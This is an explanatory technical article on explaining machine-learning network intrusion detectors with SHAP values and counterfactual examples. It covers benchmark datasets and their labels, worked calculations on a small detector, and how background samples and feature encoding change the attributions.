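# Explaining machine-learning intrusion detectors with SHAP and counterfactual examples, and the labels these methods need

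## What a learned intrusion detector computes, and two ways to explain it

A network intrusion detection system is software that monitors traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. Older systems compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns that experts have written down for known attacks. A learned detector instead uses a function that an algorithm has fitted to a large collection of past connections, each labeled as normal or as an attack, to separate the two. Even a very accurate function may give the security team only a class name or a number.

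Two kinds of methods try to fill that gap. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the detector's output for one connection among the input features, giving each a positive or negative share. Counterfactual methods search for a slightly altered version of the connection that the detector would classify differently. Both work on the numbers that the detector receives.

### From packets to flow records

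Traffic arrives as a continuous stream of packets, but a conventional machine-learning model needs a row of fixed length. The usual solution is to group the packets into flows. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the Internet standard for exchanging flow data, defines a flow as the packets that pass a given point in the network within some time interval and have certain properties in common. Traditionally, those properties are the "5-tuple" of source and destination address, source and destination port, and transport protocol. A flow record is a row of facts about one flow, such as its total number of bytes.

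Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the source code of one extraction tool, CICFlowMeter, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*. The tool opens a flow when a packet belongs to no active flow. Later packets with the same 5-tuple, in either direction, join that flow. The flow ends after a timeout (120 seconds in the dataset they studied) or, for TCP traffic, at the first packet with a FIN flag, which marks the end of one side's data. The tool then outputs a row of 83 features, including the flow's duration, the number of packets sent forward and the average gap between packets.

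Some features describe more than a single connection. *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the task page of a 1999 data-mining contest, hosted by the University of California, Irvine, defines *count* as the number of connections to the same host in the past two seconds, and *serror_rate* as the percentage of those connections with SYN errors. A SYN is the packet that opens a TCP connection, and SYN errors accumulate when connections are opened but never completed. A third feature, *logged_in*, is 1 after a successful login and 0 otherwise. The table shows part of two real rows from the NSL-KDD benchmark, as reproduced in the security dataset catalogue of fkie-cad, a group at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE. Neptune is an attack that floods a host with connection openings and never completes them.

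| Feature | Row labelled "normal" | Row labelled "neptune" |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol and service | TCP, http | TCP, bgp |
| Bytes sent / received | 281 / 1,951 | 0 / 0 |
| *logged_in* | 1 | 0 |
| *count* | 30 | 138 |
| *serror_rate* | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Changing this one connection can't change *count*, because *count* describes the neighbouring connections. This matters for methods that propose altered records.

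### Three benchmarks and the origin of their labels

NSL-KDD has the longest history. In 1998, MIT Lincoln Labs simulated a US Air Force local network for an evaluation programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It ran attacks against the network and recorded nine weeks of traffic. The 1999 KDD Cup contest used a version of this data with about five million training records. Ten years later, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues found in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* that about 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. They removed the duplicates, ran 21 trained classifiers on the rest, and drew a sample that favoured records some of the classifiers got wrong. The resulting dataset, NSL-KDD, has 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records. Each has 41 features: basic ones such as duration and bytes, traffic features such as *count*,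 and content features such as the number of failed logins. The attacks fall into four classes: denial of service and probing, which are noisy, attacks in which an outsider gains local access to a machine, and attacks in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights.

Removing the duplicates changed the proportion of attacks as well as the size of the dataset. Tavallaee and colleagues counted attacks as 80% of the original training records but only 24% of the distinct ones. Any method that compares a record with an average over the dataset, as SHAP does, will produce different results on the two versions. Early work on explanations relied on NSL-KDD, although the data are old and synthetic. fkie-cad advises using them with reservations, if at all, and the University of New Brunswick, whose researchers made NSL-KDD, now lists it as unavailable.

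For the second benchmark, UNSW-NB15, researchers at the Canberra campus of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) used a commercial traffic generator to produce normal traffic and nine types of attack. It has 2,540,044 records, and a predefined split has 175,341 for training and 82,332 for testing. According to fkie-cad's *UNSW-NB15*, the dataset has 49 columns: 5 flow identifiers, 13 basic features, 8 content features, 9 time features, 12 additional features and 2 columns for the label. The generator ran for 16 hours at one attack per second and for 15 hours at ten per second. The labels come from the generator's own log, but the sample rows in the catalogue include records that have identical features and different attack names. The University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets* include another version of UNSW-NB15, built on the NetFlow record format, with 2,365,424 flows, 5.4% of them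 attacks. The number of records evidently depends on the extraction tool as well as on the traffic.

The newest of the three, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, covers five working days in July 2017 on a test network where software imitated 25 users. There were no attacks on Monday. On the other days the researchers ran attacks on a timetable. On Wednesday, for instance, they ran a denial-of-service tool called Hulk from 10:43 to 11:00, from a known machine against a known web server. CICFlowMeter turned the captured traffic into more than 2.8 million flows in 15 classes, with features that mostly summarise packet sizes, timing and TCP flags. The researchers gave every flow between attacker and victim inside an attack's time window that attack's label, whatever the flow contained. Engelen and colleagues later reconstructed or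 relabelled more than a fifth of the traffic.

The samples in fkie-cad's *CIC IDS2017* show two versions of these files, one with network addresses and one without. A detector that receives the source address can learn to associate the attacker's machine with the attack class without learning anything about attacks. For this reason, Engelen and colleagues recommend checking which features a classifier relies on. Explanations are useful for this check before any analyst sees an alert.

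The true labels in all three benchmarks are known because the attacks were staged on a known schedule. A company monitoring its own live network has no such schedule.

### Training a detector, and one wrong alert

Supervised training turns labelled records into a detector. In the notation of Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, the model computes a probability p(y = k | x, w) that record x belongs to class k, where w stands for adjustable weights. Training searches for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the labelled class. With two classes, y = 1 for an attack and y = 0 for normal traffic, and p the probability of an attack, the penalty for one record is

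−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

Training adds this up over all the records. The weights then stay fixed, and the detector needs no labels to score new traffic.

A detector small enough to work through by hand needs only three inputs, modelled on the contest features above. Let c be the scaled number of recent connections to one host, e the share of those connections with SYN errors, and l a flag that is 1 after a login and 0 otherwise. The detector computes

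z = 2c + 3e − l − 1

and raises an alert when z is above 0. To read z as a probability, put it through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which makes the alert threshold equal to p = 0.5.

Suppose that a harmless monitoring tool checks a server repeatedly, never logs in, and occasionally fails to open a connection, so c = 0.9, e = 0.1, and l = 0. The score is 1.8 + 0.3 − 0 − 1 = 1.1, which gives a probability of about 0.75, and the detector raises an alert. The normal NSL-KDD records that Marino and colleagues' models misclassified as denial of service were similar, typically showing many connections to one host and few logins.

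The label determines which way the same record moves the weights in training. If the tool's record is labelled "normal", its penalty is −ln 0.25, about 1.39, and training lowers the weights on c and e. If it is labelled "attack", the penalty is only 0.29 and training raises those weights, making the detector even more likely to flag monitoring tools.

### What the errors cost

The alert on the monitoring tool is a false positive, meaning normal traffic classified as an attack. The opposite error is a missed attack, which is an attack classified as normal. A missed attack can end in a breach, and since it triggers no alert, nobody is prompted to ask for an explanation of it. A false positive takes up an analyst's time, and although the time spent on one may be trivial, there is rarely just one.

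The arithmetic is unkind, as an example in UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, a university lecture, makes clear. Suppose that 1% of connections are attacks and that the detector classifies 90% of each kind correctly. Out of 10,000 connections, 100 are attacks, and 90 of them raise alerts. Of the 9,900 normal connections, 990 raise alerts too. So 990 of 1,080 alerts, about 92%, are false. In general, if π is the share of attacks in the traffic, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

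P(attack | alert) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, a detector's performance depends almost entirely on f. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detector's performance. An earlier version, Axelsson (1999), estimated that a useful system would need a rate of around 1 in 100,000. That figure rests on assumptions about how rare attacks are, but the general conclusion does not depend on them. A dataset in which 80% of the records are attacks, like the original contest data, hides the problem.

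How much this hurts in practice is less clear. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is a qualitative study of how the analysts who sort through alerts in security operations centres see false alarms, so its title should not be read as a measured rate. It describes "alarm burnout" and calls for tools whose alarms an analyst can interpret. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), also based on interviews, found that false positives had no significant impact on the operations it considered, according to the summary in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026). Managers and analysts disagreed on some points in the 2019 interviews, so the answer may depend on who is asked.

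### One decision or the whole model, a share or a change

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all records, while a local explanation describes one decision. The small detector's formula is a complete global description, in which SYN errors have the largest weight, 3. That weight is a poor guide to the alert on the monitoring tool, where the error term added only 0.3 to the score and the connection count added 1.8. An analyst investigating an alert needs the local explanation, and an engineer who wonders whether the detector has memorised an address needs the global one. Nobody can get either explanation by reading the formula of a deep neural network, so explanation methods estimate them by feeding the model many inputs and comparing the outputs, or by using its gradients.

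A feature attribution gives every input a signed share of the output. For this alert, c contributed most of the push towards "attack". A counterfactual example is another record, close to the original, that the model puts in a chosen class. Changing c to 0.3 and leaving everything else unchanged gives a score of 0.6 + 0.3 − 0 − 1 = −0.1, so there is no alert. The attribution shows the analyst which inputs to examine, and the counterfactual also shows how far a value would have to move to change the result.

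Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, consider this a decisive advantage. They argue that attributions leave analysts to work out a countermeasure themselves, whereas the changed values in a counterfactual can become one, such as a traffic-filtering rule. That is plausible for real attacks, but it is much less clear what the team should do about the monitoring tool given c = 0.3. They could make the tool poll less often, exempt its address or retrain the detector, and the counterfactual gives no reason to prefer any of these.

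Counterfactual explanations in intrusion detection grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model changes its output. In 2018, Marino and colleagues used that technique to find the smallest change that corrects a misclassification. By 2020 researchers were also applying SHAP to intrusion detection, and attribution methods have dominated since. Galwaduge and Samarabandu report that researchers often use SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one record, but rarely use counterfactuals. They call the 2018 paper the earliest related attempt and object that its method works only on records already known to be misclassified.

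That objection leads to a difficulty that runs through the whole subject, which is that harmless and malicious traffic can produce identical records. An attacker's scan of the server could also produce c = 0.9, e = 0.1 and l = 0. The detector would then give the scan the same score as the monitoring tool. With the same settings, SHAP would give it the same shares and a counterfactual search would return the same altered record, even though the alert would be correct for the attacker and false for the monitoring tool. What can an analyst learn about an alert from each kind of explanation, and who had to know that the monitoring tool's traffic was harmless?

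## Computing SHAP values for one alert

The monitoring tool's record scored 1.1, above the alert threshold of 0. SHAP compares this score with the detector's average score on a sample of other records, called the background sample, and divides the difference among the inputs. The calculation uses only the detector, the record and the background sample, so nobody has to know whether the alert was correct. However, labels may be used to choose the background sample. For this alert, that choice determines whether the SYN errors count for or against an attack.

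### Sharing credit between features that act together

SHAP is based on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The earnings are hard to divide because team members, like the features of a record, can contribute more together than separately.

Shapley's method adds the features in every possible order and credits each one with its average contribution. Suppose that a detector outputs 1 when the connection count and the share of SYN errors are both high, and 0 otherwise. A flood has high values for both, and a typical background record has low values for both. If we start from the background record and raise the count to the flood's value first, the count adds 0 and the SYN errors then add 1. In the other order the amounts swap, so each feature gets an average of ½. Changing only one feature at a time gives credits that don't add up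 to the total change in output, which is 1. Lowering either feature in the flood's record drops the output from 1 to 0, so each would get 1, for a total of 2. Raising either feature alone in the background record has no effect, so both would get 0.

In general, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where M is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The second bracket is the amount that i adds when it joins S, and the fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty set, 1/6 for joining either of the other features alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

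*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) lists four properties that only this formula satisfies together. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and the base value v(∅). Symmetry means that two features that add the same amount to every subset get equal shares, as the count and the errors did above. The dummy property means that a feature that never changes the output gets a share of 0. Linearity, or additivity, means that the shares for the sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each model, so a program can explain a forest one tree at a time.

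In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP and proved a similar uniqueness result for all methods that explain an output as a base value plus one share per feature. They also asked people recruited online to divide credit among the inputs in two short stories, one about symptoms and one about winnings. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks. The stories had two or three inputs each and only 30 and 52 respondents, so the results are weak evidence about analysts facing 41 features.

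The uniqueness proof also takes v as given. A detector with 41 inputs can't run on only 12 of them, so someone has to decide what it means for the other 29 to be "absent". Most disagreements about SHAP come from that decision.

### KernelSHAP, step by step

KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, finds v(S) by keeping the alert's values for the features in S, copying the rest from a background record and scoring the combined record. It repeats this for each record in the background sample and averages the scores.

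The running example uses a mixed sample of normal traffic and attacks in which c averages 0.5, e averages 0.3 and half of the records have a login. Because the small detector is a weighted sum, scoring the average feature values gives the same result as averaging the scores of individual records. The detector's three features form eight subsets.

| Values kept from the alert | c, e, l in the hybrid | Score |
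|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.2 |
| e | 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 | −0.2 |
| l | 0.5, 0.3, 0 | 0.9 |
| c and e | 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.6 |
| c and l | 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 1.7 |
| e and l | 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0.3 |
| all three | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 1.1 |

Adding c raises the score by 0.8 whatever else is present, so its share is +0.8. By the same reasoning, e's share is −0.6 and l's is +0.5. The base score of 0.4 and the three shares add up to 1.1.

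A linear model doesn't need the table. A feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its background average, for example 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) for c. The base is the model's score at the averages. Lundberg and Lee's formula uses only the intercept as the base, here −1, so the base and shares would add up to less than the model's score. Aas and colleagues give a version in which they add up to the score.

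Most detectors are not linear, and the number of subsets doubles with every feature. The 41 features of NSL-KDD have 2⁴¹ subsets, about 2.2 trillion. At a million records a second, scoring them all against a single background record would take 25 days. KernelSHAP avoids this by treating the problem as a regression. The Shapley values are the numbers φ₀, φ₁, …, φ_M that minimise

Σ k(S) × [ v(S) − (φ₀ + sum of φⱼ for j in S) ]²,

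with the sum over all subsets and the weights

k(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ],

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and for the full set, which forces the base and the total to be exact. Between these extremes the weights are extremely uneven. With 41 features, a subset of one feature has a weight of 1/41, while a subset of 20 has a weight of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³. A modest random sample of subsets can therefore do most of the work. The procedure is:

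1. Choose the model output to explain and draw the background records.
2. Draw subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to k(S), and add the empty and full sets.
3. For each subset, build one hybrid per background record, score the hybrids and average the scores.
4. Fit a linear regression of these averages on indicators that are 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one, counting the sampled subsets equally and forcing the base and the total to their exact values.
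5. Read off the coefficients as the shares.

If a team uses the same subsets to explain many alerts from one model, the matrix algebra in step 4 has to run only once, as Aas and colleagues point out. Step 3 still takes a lot of computation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used 1,500 subsets and 40 background records for a random forest with 12 input features. Each explanation required 60,000 hybrids and took about 2.5 seconds.

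Patel also turned off the SHAP library's default feature selection during the regression, because it can set shares to exactly zero and stop them from adding up to the model's output. With it off, the shares added up to the output to within rounding error in all 3,240 explanations. This is evidence that the code works, but it doesn't test the sampling, because the regression forces the sum to be right however few subsets it uses. A better check of the sampling is to run KernelSHAP again with another random seed and see how much the individual shares change.

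### Shortcuts for trees and neural networks

For tree ensembles such as random forests, a program can calculate SHAP values without random sampling. It compares the alert with one background record and follows the path to one leaf of a tree. A hybrid of the two records reaches that leaf only if it has the alert's value for every feature on which the background record would leave the path, and the background record's value for every feature on which the alert would leave it. The program can work out what the leaf adds to each feature's share by counting these features, so it doesn't have to list the subsets.

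*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced two versions of TreeSHAP, only one of which compares records in this way. The default version uses no separate background sample. When a split depends on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training records went each way, so the proportion of attacks in the training data affects the result. For T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of D, its running time grows as TLD², whereas direct enumeration over M features would take TLM2ᴹ. The optional version, interventional TreeSHAP, uses a background sample and gives exactly the values that KernelSHAP estimates. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) later formally proved why it works. Anyone who reports "TreeSHAP values" should say which version produced them.

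DeepSHAP, the variant for neural networks, splits the network into simple components, works out how much each component's output changes per unit of change in its input, and multiplies these ratios backwards from the output to the features. If its output is the probability p, the small detector has two such components, a weighted sum and the logistic function. With the mixed averages as a single background record, the sum rises by 0.7 and the probability by 0.152 between that record and the alert, a ratio of about 0.217. DeepSHAP multiplies the shares of the sum by this ratio, which gives +0.173 for c, −0.130 for e and +0.108 for l. Going through all eight subsets gives +0.170, −0.124 and +0.106. The approximation is close here, but errors can build up in a network with many layers.

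The original DeepSHAP compared every record with one average record. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the correct method is to compute the shares against each background record separately and then average them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a survey by Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), classifies DeepSHAP as biased but free of sampling noise, so repeating the calculation with the same background gives the same answer, whether or not it is correct.

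### The same alert against two backgrounds

We can keep the same detector and alert but replace the mixed sample with one that contains only normal traffic. Most records in this new sample have a login, and few have SYN errors.

| | Mixed background | Normal traffic only |
|---|---|---|
| Average c, e, l | 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.05, 0.8 |
| Base score | 0.4 | −1.25 |
| Share of c | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| Share of e | −0.6 | +0.15 |
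| Share of l | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Base plus shares | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The share of e changes sign with the background, and both figures are correct. The tool had SYN errors on 10% of its connections, which is low for a sample full of floods but high for normal traffic. With the mixed background, SHAP explains why this record scores higher than the sample average. With the normal background, it explains why the record scores higher than ordinary traffic, which is closer to what an analyst wants to know about an alert. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) makes it a rule to decide which comparison is of interest and then choose the background to fit.

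Comparing the alert with normal traffic requires knowing which records are normal, but it does not require a label for the alert itself. To avoid labelling, one can use records that the detector classifies as normal, but then the background includes attacks that the detector missed.

A mixed background needs no labels, but the SHAP values depend on the proportion of attacks in it. Suppose that the mixed sample above is half normal traffic and half attacks. The attacks must then average 0.55 on e. If the proportion of attacks is π, the share of e is 0.15 − 1.5π, which is positive when π is below 10% and negative when it is above 10%. Nearly half of the records in the NSL-KDD training file are attacks, but on a live network the proportion is usually tiny. For the same detector and the same alert, the share of e could therefore be negative in the laboratory and positive in operation.

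By the same formula, if one in ten of the background records labeled normal were really attacks, the share of e would be exactly zero, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the SYN errors had nothing to do with the alert.

With a background record of all zeros, SHAP values depend on how the features are coded, so this background isn't neutral. Reading the detector's formula term by term gives the same values as SHAP with this background. The login flag then gets no credit, because its value in the alert is also 0. If we rewrite the detector with the opposite flag, which is 1 when nobody has logged in, the missing login gets a share of +1, although every record's score stays the same. Chen and colleagues show the same effect with a model that records gender as 0 or 1.

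### Which output, and on which scale

With a two-class detector, it matters little which class's score analysts explain, because the score for "normal" is the score for "attack" with its sign reversed, and the shares are reversed in the same way. A detector that distinguishes the five NSL-KDD classes has five outputs, and so five sets of 41 shares. Analysts usually explain the output for the class the detector picked, which requires no label. Because SHAP values are linear in the model's output, subtracting the shares for probing from those for denial of service shows why the detector chose denial of service over probing. Explaining the output for the true class requires a label, as does a TreeSHAP option that divides up the model's loss, its penalty on that record. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, has no class outputs, so analysts usually explain its reconstruction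 error instead.

The other decision is whether to explain the log-odds or the probability. The score z is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and it can grow without limit, while p levels off near 1. The choice matters when comparing the monitoring tool with a flood that has c = 1, e = 1 and l = 0, again using the mixed averages as one background record. On the log-odds scale, the share of c is larger for the flood than for the tool, 1.0 against 0.8. On the probability scale it is smaller, 0.11 against 0.17, because the flood's SYN errors alone bring the probability close to 1, so the connection count can add little. Log-odds are better for comparing evidence between alerts. Probabilities are easier to read, but readers may mistake a small share in a near-certain alert for weak evidence.

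### Hybrid records that no network could produce

When KernelSHAP copies some values from the alert and others from a background record, it treats the two groups of features as independent, which network features seldom are. For example, if the flood from the NSL-KDD sample, with 0 bytes sent and received, is given *logged_in* = 1 from the normal row, the resulting record describes a successful login with no data transferred. Similarly, a flow of 3,000 bytes in 2 seconds has a rate of 1,500 bytes per second. If its duration is replaced with that of a 10-second flow, the recorded rate is still 1,500 when it should be 300.

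Such contradictions are common once features change separately. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) checks eight arithmetic relations between CICFlowMeter features, both in clean test flows and in flows altered by simulated attacks on the detector. All eight held in every clean flow, but at least one relation involving a changed feature failed in 74% to 93% of the altered flows. SHAP did not produce those flows, but its hybrids break the same relations because they also change features separately. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) repairs KernelSHAP's hybrids so that they obey stated network rules.

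Training never constrained the detector's output on impossible records, so having to score them can make its explanations wrong. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, using a task close to intrusion detection. They generated records with 20 features that normally move together, and made outliers in which the first five features moved the opposite way. Their model found every outlier. A correct explanation would give those five features the largest shares, but with independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed to do so when the data had little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. The hybrid records created by the replacement also broke the usual pattern, so the model treated many of them as outliers.

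The alternative is conditional replacement, which fills in only values that are plausible given those already present. Aas and colleagues developed several ways to do this. One gives more weight to training records that resemble the explained record on the features in S. In simulations with a linear model and three normally distributed features, all their methods were more accurate than plain KernelSHAP whenever the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. They measured accuracy against the conditional Shapley value, though, which presupposes that the user wants conditional replacement.

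Conditional replacement can give a share to a feature that the detector doesn't use. NSL-KDD has a second SYN error rate, *srv_serror_rate*, which covers recent connections to the same service. Suppose that it always equals e and that the small detector doesn't use it. Independent replacement gives *srv_serror_rate* a share of 0 and leaves e with −0.6. Conditional replacement gives each −0.3, because either value determines the other. The conditional shares would mislead an engineer who wants to know which columns the detector uses.

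Independent replacement can also mislead, for example when an engineer is checking whether a model uses forbidden information. Frye and colleagues retrained an income model so that it no longer depended directly on a person's sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of the data, and the share credited to sex under independent replacement fell to zero, although other features evidently carried much of the same information. A zero share for the source address therefore does not prove that a detector has stopped using information that identifies the attacker's machine.

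Chen and colleagues accept independent replacement for finding out how the model computes its output and conditional replacement for finding out what information it depends on. They note that conditional values are much harder to estimate. Independent replacement seems the better default for debugging a detector, provided that the user doesn't rely much on how SHAP splits the credit among closely related features. Aas and colleagues suggest reporting one total for a group of such features, which would suit the SYN error rates.

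Some researchers would replace SHAP's statistical approach with a logic-based one. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) compares SHAP with VoTE-XAI, which uses logic to find a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the detector's decision. Across three datasets of mobile network traffic, the two methods selected markedly different features. VoTE-XAI selected fewer features, chose them more consistently across alerts of the same attack type, and included all of SHAP's top-ranked features.

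### How the encoding of features changes the shares

Categorical features in a flow record, such as the protocol, have to be converted to numbers before a model can use them. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (Ayan, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) replaced each protocol, service and connection flag in NSL-KDD with an integer code. Each of these features then gets a single SHAP value, but averaging the codes produces meaningless values such as protocol 1.4. This is a problem when the background data consists of cluster averages, which are commonly used to save time. Patel avoided it by using real training records.

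One-hot encoding uses a separate 0/1 column for each category, so a TCP connection can get one share for being TCP and another for not being UDP. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) add up the shares of such columns in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, but the hybrids can still be TCP and UDP at once. A cleaner approach, used by both Patel and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), is to put the encoding step inside the model and run SHAP on the original columns.

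Binning numerical features raises a similar issue. Hwang and colleagues studied models of income and health insurance built on US census data. For one person, sorting age into 12 bins without changing the model cut age's share from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved it from first place to fifth. When they retrained the model on binned ages, age's rank changed by up to 20 places. They warn that a company could use binning to hide its model's reliance on age.

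Patel proved that, for KernelSHAP with an unchanged model, binning is equivalent to explaining the binned record against a binned background. In the running example, suppose c has two bins, the lower and upper halves of its range, with midpoints 0.25 and 0.75. The tool's c becomes 0.75 and its score becomes 0.8, so it still triggers the alert. If the binned background still averages 0.5, the share of c drops from +0.8 to +0.5.

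Patel's own experiment, also on census data, reports milder effects than Hwang's. Binning age changed its share by 2.4 to 59 times as much as rerunning KernelSHAP with a new seed did. Yet the three most important features typically stayed the same, and at most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed. The results are compatible, since Hwang and colleagues report the largest shifts and Patel reports medians. Neither experiment used network traffic, but durations, byte counts and port numbers are obvious candidates for binning. A team that only wants a list of the main features may never notice the effect, but one that compares the sizes of shares between two versions of a detector should first make sure that both use the same bins.

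## Using SHAP values to describe attack classes and trace errors

A set of SHAP values explains one alert. To find out what a detector generally classifies as a denial-of-service attack, or why it keeps flagging monitoring tools, an engineer has to combine the SHAP values of many records. The engineer can group these records by the class the detector assigned without any labels, but needs labels to group them by true class and for most ways of tracing errors.

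### What averages and plots hide

The usual summary is each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over many records, drawn as a bar. Ignoring the signs keeps positive and negative values from cancelling out, but the bar then doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered the model's output.

The bar also combines how strong an effect is with how often it occurs. Suppose an engineer uses the normal-traffic background to explain the small detector's output for 990 normal records and 10 floods with e = 1 and no login. Every normal record has the average error share of 0.05, and 80% of them have a login. The SYN errors then get a SHAP value of 0 in each normal record and 2.85 in each flood, so their mean absolute value is about 0.03. The login flag gets −0.2 with a login and +0.8 without one, so its mean absolute value is about 0.32. The chart ranks the login flag far above the SYN errors, even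 though the errors are the main reason for every flood alert. If half of the records were floods, the order would reverse, with 1.43 for the errors and 0.56 for the login flag. The ranking therefore depends on the proportion of attacks in both the background sample and the records that the engineer chooses to explain.

A summary plot avoids this by drawing a dot for every record. Each feature has a row, the dot's position gives the feature's share in that record, and its colour gives the feature's value. Lundberg and colleagues used one on a model of mortality risk for 14,407 people. Some medical tests with low average shares had long tails of dots, which belonged to the few people whose abnormal results strongly affected the model's prediction. The ten floods would similarly appear as a small group of dots at 2.85. But because each feature has its own row, the plot doesn't show whether extreme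 dots for SYN errors and the connection count come from the same record. Lundberg and colleagues also clustered people by their whole sets of shares, which keeps that information. Clustering alerts this way would group those that the detector raised for similar reasons, and it needs no labels.

Another option is to divide a feature's range into intervals and average the shares within each. This shows how the share changes with the value, but the average can differ from every record's actual share. The earlier detector, for example, outputs 1 only when the connection count and the SYN errors are both high. With a quiet record as the background, the count's share is ½ in a flood and 0 on a busy, healthy server with few errors. If the "high count" interval holds equal numbers of each, its average is ¼. A dependence plot, which shows each record's share against the feature's value, would show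 two separate bands. Lundberg and colleagues found a similar spread for blood pressure, where the same reading of 180 added more risk for younger people than for older ones.

### Comparing two designs of detector

*An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2020) uses SHAP to explain two kinds of neural network trained on NSL-KDD. The one-vs-all design uses a separate network for each class to predict whether a record belongs to that class. The multiclass design uses one network that divides the probability among all classes.

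One way to compare two such designs is to list the 20 features that matter most to each for one type of attack and count how many appear on both lists. For example, the lists might share 10 features.

An overlap of 10 between two lists of 20 would be no better than chance if the lists came from NSL-KDD's 41 original features, since two random lists would share about 10 on average. One-hot encoding turns those features into 122 columns, and two random lists of 20 columns would share only about 3. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without this baseline. The lists may also disagree less than they appear to, because NSL-KDD has several SYN error rates that nearly duplicate one another, and two networks that had learned the same thing about floods could each favour a different one.

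The two lists can differ without either being wrong. The one-vs-all network for denial of service separates that class from everything else at once, while the multiclass network compares it with each of the other classes, so the two networks could well use different features.

Wang and colleagues judged the explanations by whether the leading features fit the known traits of each attack. For example, a high rate of SYN errors fits Neptune, which floods a host with unfinished connections. This comparison is a reasonable check on the detector if the explanation is known to be accurate. It is a poor check on the explanation itself, because a broken program could pass by listing SYN errors for every flood, while an accurate explanation would fail if the detector had memorised the attacker's address.

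### Comparing an alert with past mistakes

If false positives tend to have different SHAP values from correct alerts, an analyst might recognise a new one by its shares. Mia, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Analyze SHAP Plots to Diagnose Misclassifications in ML-based Intrusion Detection*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Run the detector on labelled test data and sort the records into correct alerts, false positives, correct "normal" verdicts and missed attacks.
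2. For each group, store the mean SHAP values of its 20 most important features.
3. When a new alert arrives, draw its SHAP values as bars over those of the correct alerts, and again over those of the false positives. For a new "normal" verdict, use the other two groups.
4. Count the overlapping bars, and assign the record to the group that it overlaps more.
5. If the two plots look equally close, accept the detector's verdict when its probability is at least 0.9.

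The new record needs no label, but the records in all four groups do, because sorting verdicts into right and wrong requires knowing which records were attacks. Missed attacks are the hardest group to collect on a live network because they raise no alert for an analyst to investigate.

With the mixed background, the monitoring tool's shares were +0.8 for c, −0.6 for e and +0.5 for l. A flood with c = 1, e = 1 and no login has shares of +1.0, +2.1 and +0.5. Because the shares for e have opposite signs, the tool's record would look unlike correct flood alerts and much like earlier false positives from similar tools. An attacker's scan with the same values of c, e and l as the tool would also look like those false positives, and the analyst would dismiss it.

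Mia and colleagues tested the method on CIC-IoT-2023, which has traffic from internet-connected devices; NF-UQ-NIDS-v2, a large collection of NetFlow records; and HIKARI-2021. They balanced normal traffic and attacks in the test data and used XGBoost, which builds an ensemble of decision trees, as the detector. In that order, it wrongly flagged 0.12%, 0.50% and 14.10% of normal records and missed 0.51%, 1.43% and 0.16% of attacks. One computer science graduate student then acted as the analyst and judged 100 records from each dataset without seeing the labels.

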